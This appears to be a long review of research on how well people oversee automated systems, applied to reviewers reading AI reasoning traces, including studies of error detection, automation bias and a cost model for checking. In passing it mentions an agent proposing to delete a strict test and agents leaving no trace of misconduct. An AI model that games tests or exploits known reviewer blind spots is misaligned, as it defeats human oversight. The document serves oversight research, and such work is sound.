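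One possible reason is that a recommendation gives a trained person something to check, while a missing alert gives no sign that checking is needed. Alberdi (2009) argues more generally that people call several different mechanisms "over-reliance" and that training addresses only some of them. This suggests that training might help trace reviewers reject a monitor's false alarms but help them less in finding errors the monitor missed.

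### The out-of-the-loop problem

A person who no longer knows how to do a task can't supervise a machine doing it well, even if they pay attention. The best-known statement of this problem is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about chemical plants and similar industries. It draws on earlier studies and her knowledge of how operators worked, and reports no new experiment.

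Bainbridge's starting point was that designers often automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable. The operators then keep whatever tasks the designers could not automate, which usually include monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automatic system is difficult partly because skills fade without use. After a long time watching the system, an experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, which takes more skill than usual. Their knowledge of how the process works also fades, because people remember best what they use often and gain this knowledge by trying actions and seeing the results. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on former manual operators, and that the next generation would never have had the same practice.

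Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A supervisor who has to step in suddenly does not have that time. Bainbridge knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators otherwise switched the process to manual.

Citing Mackworth, she also wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little is happening. This overstates his results, since detection in his clock test fell only modestly in that time. She is more convincing about logs, which were a standard way to force operators to pay attention. She pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

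If a computer works faster than a person and takes more factors into account, the person can't verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. If the computer is used because human judgment wasn't good enough, the person has no clear basis for judging them. Bainbridge called this an "impossible task". She advised that where people must monitor the details, the computer should use methods they can follow and work at a speed they can keep up with, even if that is less efficient.

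A reasoning trace in ordinary language partly meets this condition, because the reader can read it step by step at any speed. It does not help a reader who could never have solved the problem, or who has forgotten how.

In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Kiris, people made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons about a specialised subject. The researchers varied how much control people kept and measured their situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and anticipating what will happen next. After the expert system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. The amount of awareness people lost depended heavily on how much control they had kept.

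Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a change from active to passive processing. Someone who has to choose a route must work out what the information means, but someone watching a program choose can see the same information without interpreting it. This explanation does not depend on distraction, and the participants had no second task. It may also apply to someone who reads a solution without first trying the problem.

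Later research has found similar effects. Endsley and Kaber tested 30 people at various levels of automation in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). While the computer worked normally, people benefited most from having it carry out the actions, but when it failed, they recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. Gouraud and colleagues cite a study in which air traffic controllers who passively watched recorded traffic were poor at detecting conflicts between aircraft, although they look for such conflicts in their normal work.

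### When the machine does more of the work

In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments to see whether these problems get worse as a machine takes over more of a task. They ranked the systems in each experiment by their degree of automation. A system ranked higher if it gave more help or helped at a later stage. The stages, in order, were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

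The original studies rarely reported effect sizes, so the meta-analysis used rank correlations. A correlation of 1 means a measure always rose as the degree of automation increased, and −1 means it always fell.

| Measure | Number of studies | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down completely | 9 | −0.34 |
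| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as rated by the person | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation generally meant better performance and a somewhat lighter workload while the system worked, but worse performance when it broke down. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees have farther to fall. The correlations for workload and situation awareness were weak, and results varied between studies. Of the 11 studies that measured situation awareness, four found no effect and two found that it improved with more automation.

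The trade-off seemed much sharper when the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In six experiments that compared these two kinds of system, the correlation was 0.68 for normal performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. The second figure appears to come from only two of the six experiments, both by researchers who also wrote the meta-analysis, so it is weaker evidence than its size suggests. If the pattern is real, people should find it harder to recover from the mistakes of a coding agent that decides what to change than from those of a tool that only marks suspicious lines.

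Neither expertise nor the number of tasks seemed to change the trade-off, although only three of the 18 experiments tested experts. That extra tasks seemed to have no effect is another sign that the out-of-the-loop problem differs from complacency.

Jamieson and Skraaning accept that Onnasch and colleagues chose their studies reasonably, but doubt that such data can predict how people will perform in any fairly complex system. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can predict from experiments on simple tasks. Their caution also applies to reasoning traces, because none of these experiments asked anyone to check an argument.

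### How to tell these failures apart

It is often hard to tell which failure occurred in an accident. Gouraud and colleagues describe the crash of an Eastern Airlines L-1011 whose crew were concentrating on a warning light and did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and the aircraft was slowly descending. Their attention was on another task, as in complacency. They may also have assumed that the autopilot would warn them of any trouble, which would be automation bias. And they had lost track of what the aircraft was doing, as people do when they are out of the loop.

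An experiment on trace reading could be just as hard to interpret. Suppose reviewers spend two hours reading traces, most of which a monitor has already approved, and the share of errors they find falls from 80% to 60%. The reviewers might be tired, answering email between traces, trusting the monitor, or out of practice at the algebra. To find out which, researchers would have to change one of these conditions while keeping the others the same.

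Researchers would also have to keep the share of flawed traces constant, because the low-prevalence effect could cause the same fall in detection if errors became rarer during the session. Recording false alarms and reading times would help distinguish people who read a flawed trace and judged it sound from people who hardly read it.

| Failure | Cause | What makes it worse | Result that would distinguish it in a study of trace reading |
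|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance decrement | Attention lapses more often, and people become less willing to report what they see | Long sessions without a break; items that come quickly and soon disappear | Readers with no other task and no machine monitor find fewer errors late in a session than early in it, and a break restores detection |
| Complacency | People give their attention to other work because the machine seems to be managing | Competing tasks; a machine whose reliability stays constant | After a spell of steady reliability, readers who also have another task spend less time on each trace and find fewer errors, while readers with no other task do not |
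| Automation bias | People use a machine's advice, or its silence, in place of their own search | Advice that is usually right; for errors of commission, no training about the bias | Readers miss more errors in the same traces when a monitor has passed them than when there is no monitor, and flag more sound traces when the monitor has wrongly flagged them |
| Out-of-the-loop problem | People lose skill and knowledge of the current situation because they are not doing the task | A long time without practice; a machine that chooses actions as well as analysing information | When told that a trace contains an error, readers who have only been supervising take longer to find and correct it than readers who have been solving similar problems themselves |

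## Is checking less always a mistake?

Checking takes time that people could spend on other work, so a person who checks a reliable machine less often may be making a sensible choice. Moray and Inagaki raised this objection to the research on complacency in 2000, and Moray returned to it in 2003. Most of the experiments had inferred complacency from missed failures. But someone who has to watch several displays one at a time will miss some events however well they divide their attention. Moray and Inagaki argued that a missed failure shows complacency only if the person looked less often than an ideal monitor would have. They also thought the word "complacency" was unfair to operators. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on how accident investigators use the term, quotes their view that such behaviour "may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

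### Comparing people with an ideal monitor

It is hard to work out how often an ideal monitor would look, though researchers can calculate the rate for a simple enough task. SKYbrary's *Complacency*, an entry in an aviation-safety encyclopedia, reports the argument that the ideal rate is so hard to establish rigorously that nobody can show an operator was complacent. That argument goes too far, because it doesn't hold for those simple tasks.

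Bagheri and Jamieson did this in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), for the flight simulation Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh used in 1993. They had already repeated the 1993 experiment with 24 people and an eye tracker, using an automated routine that corrected either 87.5% or 56.25% of malfunctions. People whose routine stayed at 87.5% throughout again caught the smallest share of its failures, and they also looked at the gauges least.

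To find the ideal rate, Bagheri and Jamieson had people look at each display at fixed intervals set by a metronome and measured how much they missed. They calculated the best way to divide attention if all three tasks mattered equally. An ideal monitor would look at the gauges every 4.3 seconds, the steering display every 1.5 seconds and the fuel display every 8.5 seconds.

By this standard, people with the steadily reliable routine looked at the gauges too little. The gap gradually narrowed, and by the eighth ten-minute block their monitoring was comparable to the other groups'. Bagheri and Jamieson took this as evidence against complacency, which is supposed to grow with long exposure to a reliable machine. But these people had checked too little for about an hour, which is complacency by Moray's definition even if they later corrected it. They also still caught fewer failures than the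 other groups after their monitoring improved, so looking too rarely was probably not their only problem.

The ideal checking rate was almost the same at both levels of reliability, even though the more reliable routine left only two failures to find in each block and the less reliable one left seven. This is because Bagheri and Jamieson measured the harm from poor monitoring as the share of failures missed, so missing both of two failures was as bad as missing all seven. If every missed failure did the same harm, an ideal monitor would check the more reliable routine less often. Whether people should check a reliable machine less therefore depends on how much harm a miss does as well as on how often the machine fails.

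### How long is it worth checking?

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, gives a formula for how long to spend checking a piece of AI work. It builds on search theory, which Bernard Koopman developed for the US Navy in the 1940s. If a defect is present, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/κ)

Here κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. The chance is 63% after κ minutes and 86% after twice as long, so each extra minute adds less than the one before. The formula has three other ingredients:

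| Symbol | Meaning | Value in Lijo's example |
|---|---|---|
| κ | Average minutes needed to find a defect that is present | 5 |
| q | Probability that the work contains a defect | varies |
| R | Minutes needed to repair a defect once the checker finds it | 10 |
| c | Minutes that a missed defect costs later, often to someone else | 600 |

Lijo assumes that each piece of work has at most one defect that matters, that repairs succeed and that there are no false alarms. The checker knows q, decides in advance how long to check, and wants to minimise the total expected minutes, including those later lost to a missed defect. Lijo also assumes that a missed defect takes up more time than a repair.

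In the first minute, the checker has a chance of about q/κ of finding a defect, and each defect found saves c − R minutes. The first minute of checking therefore saves about q(c − R)/κ minutes. That is more than the minute it costs only if q is above a threshold:

q† = κ/(c − R)

Below q† the best checking time is zero. Above it, the checker should continue until another minute of checking saves no more than a minute, which happens at

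V* = κ ln(q/q†)

With the values in the table, q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. If 10% of traces are flawed, the best checking time is 5 × ln(0.10/0.0085), or about 12 minutes per trace. If 1% are flawed, it is about 50 seconds. If 0.5% are flawed, the best checking time is zero.

A reader who follows this advice will find about 92% of the flaws when one trace in ten is flawed, but only about 15% when one in a hundred is. The reader has chosen the best checking time in both cases, but a researcher who saw this drop might suspect fatigue or complacency. The low-prevalence effect could partly be a sensible response of this kind, since Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people stopped searching sooner when targets were rare.

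In both cases, about 0.85% of all traces are flawed and get past the checker. In Lijo's model, a more accurate AI saves the checker time but does not reduce the number of missed defects until q falls below q†. This result depends on the search curve being exponential. When Lijo tried other curves, the logarithmic formula failed and the rate of missed defects was no longer constant. The exponential curve probably fits trace reading only loosely, because a trace has an end, and someone who has read carefully to the last line gains less from rereading it.

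### Long traces and serious misconduct

Five minutes is too short to check a long trace. Reading a 20,000-token trace straight through takes about an hour, so 60 minutes is a more plausible value for κ. If a missed error still wastes ten hours, the threshold q† rises to 60/590, or about 10.2%, and a reader who expects one trace in ten to be flawed should not read any of them.

The advice reverses when a missed problem would take very long to put right. Suppose the reader is looking for misconduct that would take 1,000,000 minutes to fix, about eight years of full-time work for one person. With κ at 60 minutes, q† falls to 0.006%. The table shows the best checking time per trace in each case, with R fixed at 10 minutes.

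| Case | κ (minutes) | c (minutes) | q† | 10% of traces flawed | 1% flawed | 0.1% flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short trace, ordinary error | 5 | 600 | 0.85% | 12 minutes | 50 seconds | 0 |
| Long trace, ordinary error | 60 | 600 | 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long trace, serious misconduct | 60 | 1,000,000 | 0.006% | 7.4 hours | 5.1 hours | 2.8 hours |

It may be sensible for a user to skip the long trace behind a routine answer, but a reviewer who skips an agent's trace may be making a serious mistake, even if nearly all of the agent's traces are harmless.

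The last row also shows a weakness of the formula, which sets no limit on the hours available. If one trace in 10,000 contained misconduct of this kind, the best checking time would be about half an hour per trace. Reading all 10,000 would take about 5,100 hours and give a 40% chance of finding the one bad trace. By the formula, this is worthwhile because it saves an expected 6,700 hours, but few organisations could find enough readers.

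An agent may leave no sign of misconduct in its trace. This makes it doubtful that Lijo's search curve applies to misconduct, because the curve also implies that a patient enough reader will eventually find any defect. If only half of the cases leave a sign, the threshold for reading doubles, and readers will miss the other half however long they read.

### The cost of trusting an AI too much

These calculations assume that the reader knows how often the AI is wrong. Suppose that 10% of traces are flawed but the reader believes the figure is 1%. With Lijo's original values, the reader checks each trace for under a minute instead of 12. Because they also find fewer flaws to repair, they save about 12 minutes per trace. But 8.5% of the traces now get through with a flaw, instead of 0.85%. At 600 minutes per missed flaw, the extra misses add about 46 minutes per trace, for a net loss of about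 33.5 minutes.

In general, a reader who thinks the AI is m times more reliable than it is loses

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

minutes per item, provided q is high enough that the reader would still do some checking. The loss is smaller in the other direction. A reader who believes the error rate is ten times higher than it is wastes only about 7 minutes per item, so Lijo advises people who are unsure to err on the side of distrust. The exact figures depend on the exponential curve, but Lijo also proves that for any search curve, trusting the AI too much never increases the time spent and never reduces the number of missed defects.

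Readers have trouble noticing their own over-trust because they see the 12 minutes saved, while the misses often harm someone else. Good evidence about q also takes a lot of checking. In Lijo's example, a reader can stop checking if the error rate is below 0.85%, but to be 95% confident of that, they first need to audit 352 pieces of work and find no defects. For the serious misconduct in the table above, the same rule would require about 50,000 clean audits. Moray and Inagaki's objection is therefore a weak defence for a reviewer who stops reading an agent's traces because the last few hundred looked fine.

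It can be difficult to tell afterwards whether people trusted a machine too much or checked less because mistakes mattered little to them. Lijo discusses an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task that looked like ordinary business work but that GPT-4 handled badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it took 26.2 minutes, and 60% got the right answer. By Lijo's calculation, using GPT-4 this way saved time overall only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to catch and correct. The consultants may have trusted GPT-4 too much, but even people who knew exactly how unreliable it was might have checked very little if a wrong answer in an experiment had almost no consequences for them. Lijo suggests separating the two explanations by varying the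 stakes or by telling people the error rate.

### Do people respond to effort and stakes?

Lijo has tested the checking model only on AI reviewers. The closest evidence on people comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), in which Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that following an AI's wrong advice is often a strategic choice rather than an unavoidable bias. On this view, people weigh the effort of checking the advice, or of doing the task themselves, against what they would gain from a right answer, and they accept the advice when checking isn't worth the effort.

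Five studies tested this with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In one study, 114 people worked for different bonuses, and those who could earn more for a right answer followed the AI's wrong advice less often. In other studies, explanations made no difference to how often people accepted wrong advice when the maze was easy. When it was hard, people who got an explanation accepted less wrong advice, because checking the explanation was much less work than solving the maze. Explanations also helped more when they were easier to check. In a final study, 76 people thought explanations were worth more money when the maze was harder and when the explanation was easier to understand.

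Vasconcelos and colleagues think this may explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations. In one of those experiments, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. A long reasoning trace may have the same problem. If a programmer can rewrite a function in ten minutes, a trace that takes an hour to read is of little use for checking it.

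Fok and Weld made the related argument in 2024 that an explanation helps people make better decisions only insofar as it lets them verify the AI's answer. In Lijo's model, easier verification means a smaller κ. Suppose a clearer layout halves κ for the long trace from 60 to 30 minutes, while one trace in ten is flawed and each missed flaw wastes 600 minutes. The threshold falls from about 10% to 5%, and the best checking time rises from zero to about 20 minutes. The reader now finds about half of the flaws, and the expected total time per trace, including time lost later to misses, falls from 60 minutes to about 51. Making a trace easier to check can therefore be worthwhile even if people then spend more time checking it.

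The maze studies show that people check more when the stakes rise or checking gets easier, but not that they check the right amount. Participants in those studies also kept the bonus, so the stakes were their own. A reviewer on a fixed salary does all the work of reading a trace but may lose nothing when misconduct gets through. Such a reviewer could weigh effort against stakes sensibly and still read far less than their employer or the public would want. Moray and Inagaki would then be right to blame the design of the job, but the reviewer would still miss the misconduct.

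## How well do people find errors in a reasoning trace on one reading?

People can miss an error in the first trace they read, before they have had time to tire or to learn that the model is usually right. Any effect of fatigue or growing trust comes on top of this initial miss rate. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the initial rate in *Critical or Compliant?* by giving 800 American crowd workers one trace each.

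### One trace per reader

The traces were about moral questions. Each reader saw a picture, a short description of a social situation, an AI model's step-by-step reasoning, and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. The reader then answered yes or no to the question "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" and rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they trusted the model.

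About a quarter of the readers got a sound trace, which two annotators and a separate AI model had checked. The others got a trace with one planted error. To create an omission, Park and colleagues cut a sentence that the verdict depended on and hid the gap. To create a contradiction, they rewrote such a sentence so that it conflicted with the rest of the trace. To add an invented detail, they put in something that was in neither the picture nor the description. Annotators checked 120 of the altered traces and found the intended error in 96% of them.

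Readers flagged 69.0% of the traces with a contradiction, 66.3% of those with an invented detail and 39.4% of those with an omission. They also flagged 15.5% of the sound traces. Readers missed nearly a third of the contradictions, even though each had only one trace to read and was asked directly whether it contained an error. Haste is unlikely to explain this, since the median reader took 6.8 minutes and the researchers excluded anyone who took less than one minute.

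These readers also could not have learned during the study that errors were rare or that the model was reliable, although some probably brought habits from other AI tools. Performance declined modestly in Mackworth's clock test, so people could easily miss more errors at the outset than they later miss because of fatigue, although the tasks are too different for a close comparison.

### The reader's view of the verdict

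With a false-alarm rate of 15.5%, sensitivity (d′) is about 0.75 for omissions, 1.5 for contradictions and 1.4 for invented details. Each person gave only one answer, so these figures pool answers from different people. If some readers flag traces readily and others hardly ever do, pooling can make d′ lower than it is for individual readers.

Park and colleagues' data show this. For each situation, they prepared one trace that reached the verdict most annotators had given and one that reached the opposite verdict. The table gives the share of traces that readers flagged, with d′ in brackets.

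| Verdict | Sound | Omission | Contradiction | Invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4% | 31% (1.25) | 55% (1.88) | 51% (1.78) |
| Incorrect | 27% | 48% (0.56) | 82% (1.53) | 78% (1.39) |
| Both together | 15.5% | 39.4% (0.75) | 69.0% (1.51) | 66.3% (1.44) |

When the verdict was incorrect, readers flagged more traces of every kind, including sound ones. For contradictions, the criterion (c) dropped from 0.81 to −0.15, so readers went from needing strong evidence to flagging slightly too readily. Combining a cautious group with a suspicious one also distorts the pooled d′ for contradictions, which at 1.51 is lower than the d′ for either verdict. The d′ for each verdict is also imprecise, because the 4% is only about four people. If two of them had answered differently, the d′ of 1.88 would have been about 2.2.

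Park and colleagues suggest that some readers assumed the reasoning must contain an error if they disagreed with the verdict. This assumption has some basis, because a valid argument from true premises cannot reach a false conclusion. A "sound" trace with an incorrect verdict may therefore have had a flaw outside the researchers' three categories, and some of the 27% may have been right.

Readers who follow this rule are least suspicious when they like the conclusion. They missed 45% of the contradictions in traces that reached the correct verdict. Such misses matter little to a user who only wants a right answer, but they matter more to a reviewer looking for misconduct, because an agent can misbehave and still reach an acceptable result.

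Tone also affected how often readers flagged a trace. Park and colleagues gave some traces a hedged tone ("might", "seems") and others a confident one ("it is evident that"). Readers flagged 50.4% of the hedged traces, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. The paper describes this as confident language suppressing error detection, but the percentages appear to include sound traces as well as flawed ones. The flag rate averages 46% across the three tones, which is close to the rate for all traces, whereas the rate for flawed traces alone is 58%. A confident tone may therefore have made readers less willing to flag any trace, without making them worse at telling flawed traces from sound ones.

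### Missing steps

Readers missed about 60% of the omissions, nearly twice their miss rate for the other errors. To notice a missing step, a reader has to know what should have been there, whereas a contradiction is visible in the text. Park and colleagues also suggest that readers fill in a missing premise themselves, as people do in conversation when something seems too obvious to say.

If so, some of these misses may be disagreements about what counts as an error. Suppose a trace goes from "a man is walking off with a stranger's bag" to "he is acting wrongly" without the premise that stealing is wrong. Many careful readers would say the reasoning is fine. The question readers were asked may have encouraged this, since a missing step is not obviously a "factual or logical error".

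Park and colleagues gave an AI judge the same kinds of trace with three different prompts, and the results suggest that the wording of the question matters.

| Prompt | Omissions flagged | Sound traces flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The general question that people answered | 31% | 20% | 0.35 |
| Definitions of the three kinds of error | 79% | 20% | 1.65 |
| An added instruction to look for missing premises | 90% | 50% | 1.28 |

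The definitions made the judge much better at recognising omissions, while the added instruction mostly made it more likely to report errors in general. Park and colleagues did not give the definitions to human readers, so the 39.4% reflects what people notice without being told that an omission counts as an error.

AI judges have similar trouble with clinical notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of notes on the same consultation, one sound and one with a single fact removed, added or altered. AI judges then compared each note with the transcript. Across eight designs, the judges rated the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of the time when it contained an added or altered fact, and 50% to 63% of the time when it omitted one. Guessing would give 50%. The judges did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked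 for each one in the note.

Physicians seem to miss omissions about as often as they miss objective errors, though the evidence is thin. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, a summary for clinicians, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each flawed draft. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts, and only one dealt with all four. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and about the same share of the objective errors.

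The physicians were equally poor at finding the two kinds of error, so this result is not very reassuring. It also comes from only four flawed drafts, and one unusually hard draft could hide a real difference between them. The omissions could have harmed a patient, which may have made them easier to notice than a skipped step in an argument about manners.

The physicians knew the subject, so ignorance is less likely to explain their misses than those of crowd workers. But Biro and colleagues counted an error as detected only if the physician's edits removed it before the message went out, so a physician who noticed a problem and decided to leave it would count as having missed it. Edits to a sound draft are not clearly false alarms either, because physicians may prefer their own wording. We therefore cannot use the results to separate sensitivity to errors from willingness to intervene. The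 physicians also read finished replies, which are shorter and more polished than most reasoning traces.

Park and colleagues report that omissions, the errors people miss most, are also the most common, appearing in roughly 56% to 68% of the traces they collected from six AI models. That is hard to reconcile with their finding that only 23% of the traces from one of these models contained any error. The larger percentages may be shares of the errors rather than of the traces. Even the 23% could be too high, because the AI judge that labelled the traces also flagged 20% of traces known to be sound.

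The evidence from clinical notes is better. Fox and colleagues cite three audits in which people found that omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors in AI-written notes. The proportion may be quite different in reasoning traces, because a trace can skip a step without harm, while a note is supposed to record everything important.

### Finding the exact step

Lim and colleagues report much higher hit rates. They recruited 50 people in university classes and gave each of them one problem in arithmetic, logic or factual question answering. Each person checked six traces for that problem, each in a different format, and some traces contained a planted error. Across all formats combined, readers flagged 163 of 173 flawed traces (94%) and 32 of 227 sound ones (14%). That gives a d′ of about 2.65, well above anything in the moral reasoning experiment.

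Several features of the experiment made errors easier to find. The traces were short, and their sums were easier to check than a moral judgment would be. Readers also saw the same problem six times, so if two traces gave different totals, they knew at least one was wrong. And 43% of the traces were flawed, so readers had little chance to get used to finding nothing. The 94% is probably close to the best untrained readers can do.

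Readers did worse when they had to say which step contained the error. They flagged 94% of the flawed traces but located the error in only 63%. Lim and colleagues also counted the answer "I cannot determine" as a flag. Readers picked a step in a flawed trace 153 times, and 109 of those picks were right. Some of the hits in the moral reasoning experiment may also have been vague suspicion, since nobody asked those readers where the error was.

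| Format | What the reader sees | Right step, when the reader picked one | Sound traces flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chain of thought | A plain series of steps | 21 of 22 (95%) | 2 of 26 (8%) |
| Least-to-Most | Smaller questions, answered in order | 19 of 21 (90%) | 5 of 24 (21%) |
| Self-consistency | Steps from repeated attempts, with a score for how far they agree | 30 of 41 (73%) | 13 of 104 (13%) |
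| Standard input and output | An answer with little or no reasoning | 15 of 25 (60%) | 3 of 24 (13%) |
| Plan-and-Solve | A plan, then its execution | 12 of 21 (57%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |
| Buffer of Thoughts | A general template, then its application to the problem | 12 of 23 (52%) | 4 of 23 (17%) |

Lim and colleagues conclude that plain step-by-step traces support checking best, and that the formats people prefer lead to more false alarms. But the difference in false alarms could easily be chance. Plan-and-Solve, the favourite format, led to five in 26 responses, and the plain format led to two in 26.

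The gap in finding the right step, 21 of 22 against 12 of 23, is too large to put down to chance in the same way. But the formats did not contain the same errors. Lim and colleagues planted errors in factual questions only for Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, because they could not edit the other formats cleanly. The plain format's score comes from errors planted in six problems, so a few easy ones could have raised it a lot. A plan or a template may plausibly give readers more places to look for an error, but a larger study would have to confirm this.

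### Which step led to which?

Someone looking for misconduct often wants to know why a model did something, as well as whether a step is wrong. If an agent's trace contains a complaint about a strict test and later a proposal to delete it, a reader will naturally assume that the complaint led to the proposal. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can identify such links.

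The researchers used traces that two open-weight models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, had written while solving grade-school maths problems. To find out what a sentence depended on, they deleted one earlier sentence and had the model write the later sentence again. They repeated this for each earlier sentence except the one immediately before. The model always chose its most probable next token, so random variation could not change the result. If the new sentence meant something very different from the original, the deleted sentence had influenced the original. A separate AI model rated how similar the two versions were, and the researchers set aside borderline cases.

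They then turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each showed a trace up to a highlighted sentence and marked four earlier sentences, exactly one of which had influenced the highlighted one. As a hint, readers also saw how the highlighted sentence would begin if the influential sentence were missing. The 80 readers all had university degrees and could earn a bonus for a high score.

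Readers averaged 29% correct, compared with 25% for guessing, and the best reader scored 48%. Taking longer over a question did not help, and neither did a scientific background or frequent use of AI. Accuracy held steady over the roughly hour-long test, so tiredness does not explain the low scores. On the 25 questions where at least half of the readers chose the same answer, that answer was right only about 40% of the time.

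One question shows why the task is so hard. People had to identify which earlier part of the trace led the model to write "Wait, is that right?" after calculating that 16 glasses cost $64. They most often chose an earlier calculation of the discounted price, but the correct answer was the trace's opening words, "Okay, let's see." Without those words, the model went straight on to state the total. The phrase contains no information about the glasses, but it seems to have made the model more likely to check its work.

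Levy and colleagues conclude that readers should not take reasoning traces at face value as accounts of how a model reached its answer. Their results support this for the kind of influence they measured, which is narrower than what most people mean by one step depending on another. If one sentence leads to a second, and the second to a third, the third may well stay the same when the researchers delete the first and keep the second. In that case, a reader who traced the third sentence back to the first gets no credit.

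Repetition causes a similar problem. In a question about sheep, most readers wrongly said that "4 multiplied by 20" depended on the sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. They had understood that the calculation needs this fact, but the trace repeated it just before the calculation and the original problem also stated it, so deleting one copy made no difference.

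The models solved every problem correctly and nobody asked the readers to look for mistakes, so these results don't measure how well people find errors. A person could fail this test and still notice an arithmetic error such as 4 × 20 = 90. The results matter more for reviewers who have to decide whether an agent meant to deceive someone, because they may infer a motive that fits the trace well but had little to do with what the model did.

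### Longer traces and natural errors

The traces in these experiments were much shorter than the ones that make oversight difficult. Lim and colleagues used traces of about four steps, and Levy and colleagues asked no questions about anything past the twentieth sentence. A trace of 20,000 tokens has around 1,000 sentences, assuming about 15 words a sentence.

False alarms would become a problem in long traces. Readers in the six-format experiment wrongly flagged 14% of sound traces of about four steps, or a little under 4% per step. If they applied the same standard to a sound trace of 100 steps, and each judgment were independent, they would wrongly doubt at least one step about 98% of the time. To avoid this, readers would have to demand stronger evidence before flagging a step, and they would then miss more real errors.

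Planted errors may also be easier to find than natural ones. When researchers change one sentence and leave the rest alone, the surrounding text can contradict the change and reveal the error. When a model makes its own mistake, it often carries the mistake forward, so the later steps agree with it. But long traces often contain passages where the model checks its own work, and these can point a reader to an error. They also contain mistakes that the model later corrects, and it is unclear whether a trace with a corrected mistake should count as flawed.

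Errors were far more common in these experiments than they would be in most real work. About three quarters of the traces in the moral reasoning experiment were flawed, as were four of the physicians' 18 drafts. If one trace in a hundred contained a contradiction and the rest were sound, only about one flag in 23 would be correct at the pooled rates from Park and colleagues. That assumes readers stayed as alert and as willing to flag as someone reading their first trace.

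## Does seeing the reasoning help people judge the answer?

Most users read a trace to decide whether to accept an answer, without being told to look for a flawed step. If traces help them decide, people who see traces should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, but if traces only persuade, they should accept more of both. Experiments can tell which is happening only if the AI is sometimes wrong, and in several experiments it was wrong half the time.

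### Full traces, summaries and answers alone

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) gave 559 people ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Everyone had to consult an AI chatbot at least once per problem and could ask it further questions. The AI was right on five of the ten problems. One group saw only its answers, another saw a full reasoning trace before each answer, and a third saw a short summary of the reasoning with each answer. At the end, people estimated how many problems they had solved.

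| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Own estimate of problems solved | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

The full-trace group solved the fewest problems and overestimated its scores the most. Its members gave themselves no higher scores than the answer-only group gave itself, so they overestimated more because they solved fewer problems and didn't notice.

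Two other differences between the groups could have lowered the full-trace scores. First, the full-trace group used an open-weight model, gpt-oss-20b, because GPT-5's raw traces are not available, while the other groups used GPT-5. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which both models did equally well, but gpt-oss-20b may still have been worse at explaining its answers or responding to follow-up questions. Second, the full-trace group had to press a button to see the AI's answer. Fernandes and colleagues argue that this should have encouraged people to think for themselves, which would mean the traces did more harm than the scores show. But the button could also have lowered scores, for example if some people mistook a tentative conclusion in the trace for the model's answer.

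The comparison between summaries and answers alone has fewer confounds, because both groups used GPT-5 and neither had a button. Summaries made no measurable difference to scores, but people who saw them trusted the AI more. This result is more relevant to most users of closed models, who see at most a summary of the reasoning.

### Which answers do people accept?

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) looked at right and wrong answers separately. They recruited high school graduates to judge an AI's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, which most of them could not have solved. Each person saw eight answers, four of them wrong. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation. The last column of the table gives each group's sensitivity (d′), calculated from the other two columns.

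| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 |

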